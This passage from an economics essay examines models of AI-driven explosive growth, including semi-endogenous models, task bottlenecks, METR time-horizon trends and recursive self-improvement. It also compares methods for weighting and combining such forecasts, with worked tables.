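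a + return to research > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research investment rises by 1%. It is about 0.32 based on Bloom and colleagues' figures, the inverse of their β of 3.1. If a second identical factory with identical AI workers doubles output, a is 1 and the condition holds easily. It still holds if scarce land or other limits reduce a to 0.7. With the β of 4.0 from Roodman's version of the estimate, a must exceed 0.75 instead of 0.68.

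Their second model needs no technical progress. People save a fraction s of output and spend it on machines and AI workers. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if

cost of building one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a best guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20% is enough. If an AI worker needed three times as much computing, people would have to save 43% of output, and if it needed ten times as much, all of it. The result depends heavily on a guess about the brain that cannot be checked against economic data.

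Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Neither model produced this estimate; it was their judgement after reviewing nine counterarguments, including regulation and scarce energy. They also warned that the forecast uses growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises such results as knife-edge cases, in which growth fades if a is slightly below 1. But Erdil and Besiroglu's condition allows any a above 0.68, so this objection fails unless the return to research is close to zero. The essay argues more convincingly that the return may fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply. Bloom and colleagues estimated the return from human research, and nobody has observed what happens to it when the number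 of researchers rises a thousandfold.

### The tasks that AI cannot speed up

Both models also assume that AI can do essentially all work. Benjamin Jones, an economist who has written about AI with Charles Jones, questioned this in a review of Davidson's 2021 report. He thought growth of 30% a year very unlikely.

Jones first objected to Davidson's argument that growth could rise tenfold again because it had done so once, from 0.3% to 3%. He said the ratio depends on a very uncertain starting figure. If growth started at 0.03%, it rose a hundredfold, and the same argument would make 300% growth look possible. History shows more reliably that growth rose by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that the ratio is fragile, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%. Neither way of extrapolating from one transition is strong evidence,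 so the dispute depends more on Jones's second objection, about bottlenecks.

When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy. Farming used to be about half of US output and is now a couple of per cent. The cost of computing has improved by over 30% a year for decades without speeding up overall economic growth. Jones expects AI to have a similar effect. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get passengers across town faster and might cause more congestion.

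The size of this effect depends on how easily people can substitute the output of one task for that of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1 and AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, output rises only by a factor of

(1 / share of tasks left)^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones calculated that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%. Davidson, using a σ of two-thirds, calculated that it would raise income fourfold. Both thought they were using a standard value, but in this formula Jones's answer requires a σ of about 0.37. The table compares the limits that the two values imply.

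| Share of tasks with infinite productivity | Rise in output if σ is 0.67 | Rise in output if σ is 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.3-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 90% | 100-fold | 4-fold |
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 15-fold |

A fourfold rise would allow about five years of growth at 30%, while a rise of 50% would allow about 18 months. Davidson accepted that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth, but thought AI researchers might remove some of them by inventing things that people still want. In reply to other parts of Davidson's case, Jones noted that displaced workers would resist and that AI does not obviously solve the corruption and conflict that keep many countries poor. But he found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it, which put him closer to Davidson than their first statements suggested.

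Benjamin Jones (2025) later applied the same idea to research. In his model, AI's effect on a field depends on what share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

### Feedback from AI research

AI could also speed up growth by improving AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which several kinds of research help one another and higher output pays for more of each. In the paper, "explosive" means superexponential, not growth above 30% a year.

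Whether growth accelerates in the simplest version of their model depends on the share of income that goes to labour, how quickly returns diminish in fields such as software and chip design, and how many tasks AI performs. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for a wider audience, that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough to make growth accelerate. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in ordinary production, because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware.

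The low threshold depends on setting σ to exactly 1, which rules out bottlenecks. With a σ of 0.67, the total gain from infinite productivity in 13% of tasks is about 30%, as the table above shows. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think bottlenecks are important. They found that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but they do not forecast whether it will. The forecast therefore depends on the speed of automation, which the theory does not explain, much as Solow's model depends on technical progress without explaining it.

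An economy just above the threshold might still take many decades to reach infinite output. It takes only six years in the paper's most dramatic simulation, which assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues describe their result as a statement about what is possible.

An article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, makes a different criticism of models of this kind, which usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. But some steps have to follow others, and a hundred researchers cannot finish a year-long experiment in four days. The article still concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, so it mainly criticises the evidence usually given for one.

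Forethought, where Davidson now works, has estimated the probability that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It gives about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. These figures are the researchers' judgements, and the document that presents them gives only qualitative reasons for them.

### A trend fitted to seven years of data

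Forecasters can avoid these assumptions by extrapolating a measure of AI's abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then estimates each system's time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. In January 2026, it published estimates based on a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026).

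The table extrapolates METR's three doubling times from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and METR put at 5.3 hours.

| Data fitted | Doubling time | Increase in two years | Horizon after four months | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 13-fold | 8 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 48-fold | 10 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 300-fold | 14 hours | 1,600 hours |

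The two-year forecasts range from less than two weeks of full-time work to about ten months. All three trends assume exponential growth and use the same measurements, so the forecasts differ only because the trends start at different dates. The fastest trend is fitted to only about two years of data, so its forecast extends about as far ahead as the data go back.

The choice of tasks matters too. On METR's earlier set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which implies a 22-fold rise in two years, compared with 48-fold on the new set. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR notes that the new doubling time is within the confidence interval of the old one. But a forecaster who extrapolated only the central estimate would have more than doubled the predicted two-year rise just because the tasks changed.

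METR also corrected its statistical method in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction has little effect on the trend. If only the last point in a two-year series fell by 20%, a doubling time of 88.6 days would become about 92 days.

Newer models provide a brief out-of-sample test. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March. Even the fastest trend reached only about 14 hours by March. These results count against the slow trend, though the estimates for single models have wide margins of error.

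The same result also brought the test close to its limit. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June 2026 figures as not robust. It updates its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* periodically and warns that it may skip some releases. In other estimates published in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, and Anthropic gave roughly four months. These estimates largely reuse METR's measurements, so they are not independent confirmation.

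A fitted curve also can't show why progress sped up after 2023. One possible reason is that companies began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The share of spending that goes to reinforcement learning can't rise forever, just as the share of people in research can't. If AI has instead begun to speed up its own development, doubling times could keep shrinking. If the next doubling took 88.6 days and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite in less than two and a half years.

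### Adding causes to the AI trend

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines the two approaches. Its model extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate when AI will automate coding, then adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the time horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

That rate comes from measurements, but the horizon at which AI could take over all of a company's coding is a judgement, and it can affect the forecast more. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, a simple exponential trend reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after 28 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and after 31 months if it doubles every 4.5. If full automation required a horizon of only a working month, it would come 14 to 16 months sooner.

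Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put less weight on a date and ask whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham works at METR. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

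This is the same kind of condition as a scale effect above zero in the growth models. Capability here means a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests.

| Part of the condition | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Estimated algorithmic progress, compared with a partly assumed growth in research effort |
| Effect of algorithms on capability | 6.5 | Measured effect of training compute, assuming that better algorithms act like more compute |
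| Effect of capability on research | Unknown | Almost no direct evidence |

With these values, the condition holds if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all, which implies that each point raised productivity by about 9%. They conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

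This conclusion is sensitive to the estimates behind it. The first return to research is 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The next table uses different rates and keeps everything else the same.

| Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly rise in research effort | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
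| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |

Cunningham and colleagues take the figures of 3.5 and 10 from other published estimates, and use the fivefold rise in effort only as an illustration. With tenfold algorithmic progress, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The fourfold productivity gain is probably too high, as they acknowledge, because engineers estimated it themselves and engineering is only part of research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point.

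An average over 16 points may also obscure a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19% a point, above the main threshold. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending to run AI researchers.

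Their model can still separate two things that METR's trend combines. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff numbers at leading companies have recently grown two- to threefold a year. Fast progress while these inputs are growing does not show that AI could sustain the pace without that growth. If shortages of power or money slowed the growth of compute, METR's trend could fail for the same reason growth curves failed after fertility fell. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* also identifies limits on compute and data that could slow software progress.

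Such models have also been criticized for how they count researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its alternative separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how efficiently it does them. One formula that Cunningham and colleagues suggest for measuring AI's research effort has the same problem as the standard model. Under that formula, with the estimates they cite, 11 to 120 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, would do as much research as one copy of the far more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Their calculation of the 15% threshold does not use this formula.

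Faster AI progress might also have little effect on GWP at first. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in work that computers can check easily, such as coding and mathematics, than in the wider range of abilities that most jobs require. METR's tasks are similarly biased towards software. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

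## Ways to weigh and combine the two kinds of model

Roodman's curve, the semi-endogenous models and the models of AI automation give very different forecasts for this century. A forecaster who wants one probability of explosive growth must decide how much to trust each. Several statistical methods can set these weights from data, but most need more past forecasts than exist for long-run growth. Davidson and Roodman therefore relied largely on judgement.

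### Allowing for a model to be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of an event is

P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | unsound) × P(unsound)

where the vertical bar means "given that the argument is". In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

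Serious flaws in published papers are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Growth models must be unsound much more often than that, because they all leave out important causes. But an incorrect model can still be adequate for a particular question, as Newton's mechanics is for most engineering. Roodman's equation is certainly wrong about infinite output, but it could still be adequate for judging whether growth will pass 30%.

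The formula makes the most difference when a model gives a probability close to 0% or 100%. Explosive growth by 2100 is almost certain according to Roodman's equation, but almost impossible according to the statistical forecasts based on data since 1900. The table applies the formula to each, using invented values for the two uncertain terms.

| Chance that the model is sound | Chance of explosive growth if it is unsound | Result for Roodman's equation | Result for a constant-average forecast |
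|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 91% | 1% |
| 90% | 30% | 93% | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 65% | 15% |

The two models contradict each other, so a forecaster who gives one a 90% chance of being sound can give the other at most 10%. In the last column, the result comes entirely from the two invented values, which is the method's main weakness. Ord and colleagues say the hardest term to estimate is the chance of the event if the argument is unsound, and a growth forecaster can estimate it only from other models or a general impression of history.

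The chance that an argument is sound is easier to estimate in parts:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed at the first part, the theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which is far too young, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the missing cause. Suppose a growth forecaster is 75% confident that population growth explains rising incomes, 80% confident that a particular model applies this theory well enough, and 95% confident in the calculation. The whole argument then has a 57% chance of being sound.

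A second argument for a forecast makes it less likely that all the arguments for it are unsound, provided the second could still hold if the first failed. Davidson's growth multiplier model gives Roodman's equation only limited support of this kind, because both rely on the same GWP series and the same tendency for growth to rise with output.

### Letting the data choose between models

Bayesian model averaging replaces the forecaster's guess about soundness with a calculation. Each model starts with a prior probability, and the data revise it:

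P(model | data) = P(data | model) × P(model) / the sum of this product over all the models

The combined forecast is the average of the models' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, explain that the method suits cases in which one of the candidate models is true. If none of them is, the weight still moves to the single model closest to the truth as the data grow, even if that model is a poor description.

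Suppose each decade independently has a 50% chance of fast growth and a 50% chance of slow growth. One model gives fast growth a 90% probability in every decade and another gives it 10%, so they are equally wrong. If 52 of 100 decades turn out to be fast, the data are 6,561 times as probable under the first model. If the models started with equal weights, the first ends up with 99.98% of the weight. If only 48 decades are fast, the second model gets 99.98%. In about three-quarters of such histories, one of these two bad models ends up with more than 99% of the weight.

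Biologists have the same problem when they reconstruct how species are related. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) shows for DNA and protein data that Bayesian selection can strongly support one evolutionary tree and reject the others when the models are nearly equally wrong.

This has happened in economics with the Smets–Wouters model. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, compared its standard version with the eight variants that Smets and Wouters had tested. One variant received a probability of 99% and the standard version 1%, although Smets and Wouters had continued to use the standard version. Oelrich and colleagues then built 1,000 alternative datasets by resampling blocks of the original data and repeated the comparison on each. In 35% of these datasets, one model passed 99%, but it was not always the same model, and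 five different models did so in total.

Oelrich and colleagues found that this overconfidence is likely when the models describe the data in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways the others are not, and when they underestimate how much the data vary. Roodman's equation and the semi-endogenous models clearly meet the first condition.

The probabilities also depend on how widely a modeller lets each parameter range before seeing the data. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the data place a parameter between −1 and 1. Widening the prior's scale from 10 to 100 hardly affects the estimate, but it divides the model's probability by about ten. Many theory-driven growth projections assign no probability to the data, so a forecaster would have to add stochastic detail to them before using this method.

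Both groups of statisticians see advantages in one larger model that contains the rivals as special cases. For growth, such a model could let the scale effect B be zero or positive. Davidson suggests adding such a parameter to the statistical forecasts that now assume a constant average growth rate. He suspects that, with data since 1900, the revised forecasts would give explosive growth a small probability, but a larger one than they give now. This would determine how much weight each of the two curve shapes gets, but not whether AI will change B.

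### Weights from past forecasts

Another approach is to choose weights that would have produced good forecasts. A linear pool combines two models' probabilities for each possible outcome:

combined probability = w × first model's probability + (1 − w) × second model's probability

Pooling probabilities is safer than averaging central forecasts when models disagree strongly. If one model predicts growth of 2% and another 30%, their average is 16%, which may be very unlikely under both models. Pooling their probabilities keeps growth near 2% and growth near 30% as separate possibilities.

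Stacking leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability each model assigns to the omitted observation. It then chooses the w that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the combined probabilities. In the example with 52 fast decades, stacking gives the first model a weight of 52.5%. The combined forecast is a 52% chance of fast growth, which is close to the truth even though each model's own forecast is far from it.

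However, forecasts combined using estimated weights are often no more accurate than those combined using equal weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes one explanation: errors in estimating the weights can reduce accuracy by more than the best weights would improve it. *Forecast combinations* (2022) adds that the possible improvement is often small.

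Suppose two models' errors are unrelated and their average squared errors are 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which reduce the average squared error to 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, only slightly worse. If the forecaster estimates the weights from ten past forecasts, the expected error is about 0.65, which is worse than with equal weights. The forecaster needs more than 20 past forecasts for estimated weights to do better.

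Collecting 20 non-overlapping forecasts, each 75 years ahead, would take 1,500 years. Roodman's test with earlier data covers just 14 figures, and more than half of those forecasts are for a decade ahead or less. Weights that work well for the next decade may not work for 2100. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) also lists structural breaks among the suspected reasons why estimated weights perform unreliably, and the fall in fertility is such a break.

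With enough data, the weights may matter less than the models. *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (2022) finds that estimating the weights has almost no effect on a combination's performance in large samples. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), uncertainty in the models can hide even large differences caused by the weights. Growth forecasters don't have large samples but have the same reason to improve their models before refining the weights.

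Equal weights are not neutral either, because each kind's share depends on how many models of that kind the forecaster includes. With one trend-fitting model and one theory-driven model, each kind gets half the weight. If the forecaster adds two close variants of the trend-fitting model, that kind's share rises to three-quarters without any new evidence.

### Theory as a starting point for a statistical model

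A forecaster can also combine theory and data inside one model. In *Estimating point and density forecasts for the US Economy*, Bekiros and Paccagnini describe a 2004 method by Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide for reducing overfitting in a vector autoregression. The method uses an economic theory to suggest plausible values for the parameters, and the data can then move the estimates away from those values.

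The method works as if the forecaster had added artificial data generated by the theory to the real data. The weight λ is the number of artificial observations for each real one. When λ is zero, the theory has no influence, and as λ rises, the estimates approach the theory's values. Del Negro and Schorfheide chose λ by how well the combined model accounted for American data. An intermediate value did best, so the theory was a useful guide but too restrictive to impose exactly.

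For a single parameter, if real and artificial observations are equally informative, the idea reduces to

estimate = (value from data + λ × value from theory) / (1 + λ)

The table illustrates this with B. The value from data is Roodman's 0.55, and the value from theory is the 0.15 implied by American research productivity. The waits are calculated for initial growth of 2.9% and no shocks.

| λ | Combined B | Years until output becomes infinite |
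|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 83 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 138 |
| No limit | 0.15 | 230 |

The GWP series is not a good basis for choosing λ here. Most of it comes from centuries when extra output led to more people, so a λ that fits the series well would reflect how useful the theory was under those conditions. The method has this weakness whenever conditions change, because a good fit to the past does not establish how much to rely on theory afterward.

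Tests over short periods have had mixed results. *DSGE Model Evaluation and Hybrid Models* (Paccagnini, 2011) tested the method on American output, prices and interest rates from 1980 to 2010. When the test period was short, the method forecast one quarter ahead better than its rivals. In forecasts one to five quarters ahead, a version that also used summaries of many other data series was more accurate for output, but models without economic theory were better for prices and interest rates.

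Paccagnini also reviews a simpler kind of hybrid, which keeps the theory's forecast and adds a random gap:

outcome = theory's forecast + gap

this year's gap = ρ × last year's gap + new shock

This would give a theory-driven growth projection the range of outcomes it usually lacks. For example, if ρ is 0.9 and a typical yearly shock is 2% of output, then output usually stays within about 4.6% of the theory's path. But the gap tends to shrink back towards zero, so the range does not allow for the theory being wrong about long-run growth.

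### Weighting by judgement

Davidson sets many of his weights by judgement. For example, he gives more weight to recent data for near dates and to the 10,000-year record for distant ones. His growth multiplier model lets him quantify part of this choice. It draws future changes in the growth rate at random from the changes recorded each time GWP rose by a fixed factor, 1.6 in his preferred version. A discount makes older changes less likely to be drawn. At a discount of 0.9, a change from when GWP was half as large gets 90% of full weight, and one from when it was a quarter as large gets 81%.

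| Discount | Weight of 1820 compared with 2000 | Weight of 3000 BCE compared with 2000 | Delay in the median date of explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 74% | 49% | 4 years |
| 0.9 (preferred) | 53% | 23% | 10 years |
| 0.85 | 38% | 10% | 21 years |
| 0.8 | 26% | 4% | 46 years |

Davidson considers a discount of 0.8 or lower unreasonable for long forecasts, because it makes them rely too heavily on the last 50 years. That view is defensible, but the data do not require it. Someone who thinks the fall in fertility permanently changed how growth works has good reason to discount older data much more heavily.

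Davidson also turns his confidence in a theory into a forecast. He is about 75% confident in the semi-endogenous explanation of recent growth, so he starts with a 75% chance that growth will slow if AI cannot replace workers. He then lowers this to 65%, because less capable AI might still raise growth. By starting at 75%, he treats the chance that the theory is right as the chance that its forecast comes true. But growth could slow for other reasons, or stay steady for a while even if the theory is right. He acknowledges both possibilities and assumes they roughly cancel out.

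His estimate for AI is a linear pool with weights he chose by judgement. He estimated the probability that, by 2080, AI would be able to do any job a person can do remotely. He gave 70% of the weight to a framework by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when the necessary computing power will become affordable, and 15% each to a survey of AI researchers and his own study of comparable technologies. From these he took probabilities of 50%, 45% and 15%. Their weighted average is 44%, which he rounded to 45%.

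If such AI arrives, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at 60%. He multiplies an 80% chance that AI would strongly tend to cause it by a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it. He lowered the first figure because growth models might fail once machines can replace workers, which is an informal use of the soundness formula. He says he would have chosen about 75% instead of 60% if he had estimated the chance directly. His overall figure for explosive growth by 2100 was about 30%, but he thought he might have said anything from 15% to 60% on a different day.

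Roodman does not assign his model a weight, and argues that forecasters need not formally combine an outside view and an inside view. He thinks the disagreement between them is often more useful. In his case, the conflict with conventional forecasts led him to question the assumption of constant growth. He suggests reading the projection as a sign of direction. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something the economy depends on, such as natural resources.

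This approach avoids false precision and can expose an unquestioned assumption. But without a weight, nobody can calculate how much the outside view should change a forecast or check later whether Roodman gave it too much influence.

### An illustrative mixture

The following example, which is illustrative and not a forecast, shows how the weights affect the probability of explosive growth by 2100. It assumes a 20% weight on a trend-fitting model, Davidson's growth multiplier model, and 80% on theory. The growth multiplier model's median date of 2093 implies a chance of roughly 50% by 2100. The example divides the theory's weight according to Davidson's 45% chance that AI able to replace workers arrives in time.

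| Model | Weight | Chance of explosive growth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend-fitting | 20% | 50% | 10 points |
| Theory, with AI that replaces workers | 36% | 60% | 21.6 points |
| Theory, without such AI | 44% | 2% | 0.9 points |

The total is about 32%. The 2% is Davidson's allowance for some other cause, such as a technology for running human minds on computers. The next table changes one judgement at a time and leaves the others as they are.

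| Judgement | Starting value | Range tried | Resulting probability | Effect of raising it by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the trend-fitting model | 20% | 0% to 50% | 28% to 39% | 2.2 points |
| Chance of explosive growth in that model | 50% | 0% to 100% | 22% to 42% | 2 points |
| Chance that AI able to replace workers arrives in time | 45% | 15% to 90% | 19% to 53% | 4.6 points |
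| Chance of explosive growth if it does | 60% | 5% to 75% | 13% to 38% | 3.6 points |
| Chance of explosive growth if it does not | 2% | 2% to 10% | 32% to 36% | 4.4 points |

The arrival of AI matters most, both across the range tried and per 10-point change. Its range runs from Davidson's best guess based on comparable technologies to Cotra's highest estimate. The 5% in the fourth row stands for a view like that of Benjamin Jones, who thought 30% growth very unlikely.

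This ranking depends on which trend-fitting model the forecaster uses. Roodman's original equation makes explosive growth by 2100 almost certain, so increasing its weight from 0% to 50% would raise the combined probability from 28% to 64%. The weight on the trend would then matter slightly more than the arrival of AI. But that equation starts from an unrealistically high growth rate, which is a good reason to prefer Davidson's version.

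If only AI could cause explosive growth, giving weight to the trend-fitting model would also raise the mixture's implied forecast for AI, even though GWP figures cannot be used to date AI's arrival. The trend-fitting model's 50% chance of explosive growth would require at least a 50% chance that AI arrives in time, compared with 45% in the theory-driven model.

Growth theory does not provide that date either. Davidson made his estimate in 2021, and the rapid progress METR has measured since then is a reason to raise it. Raising it from 45% to 70% would bring the total to 44%. Faster AI progress is much weaker evidence about bottlenecks, so a forecaster who accepts the higher figure but gives explosive growth only a 5% chance once such AI arrives would still get a total of about 13%.
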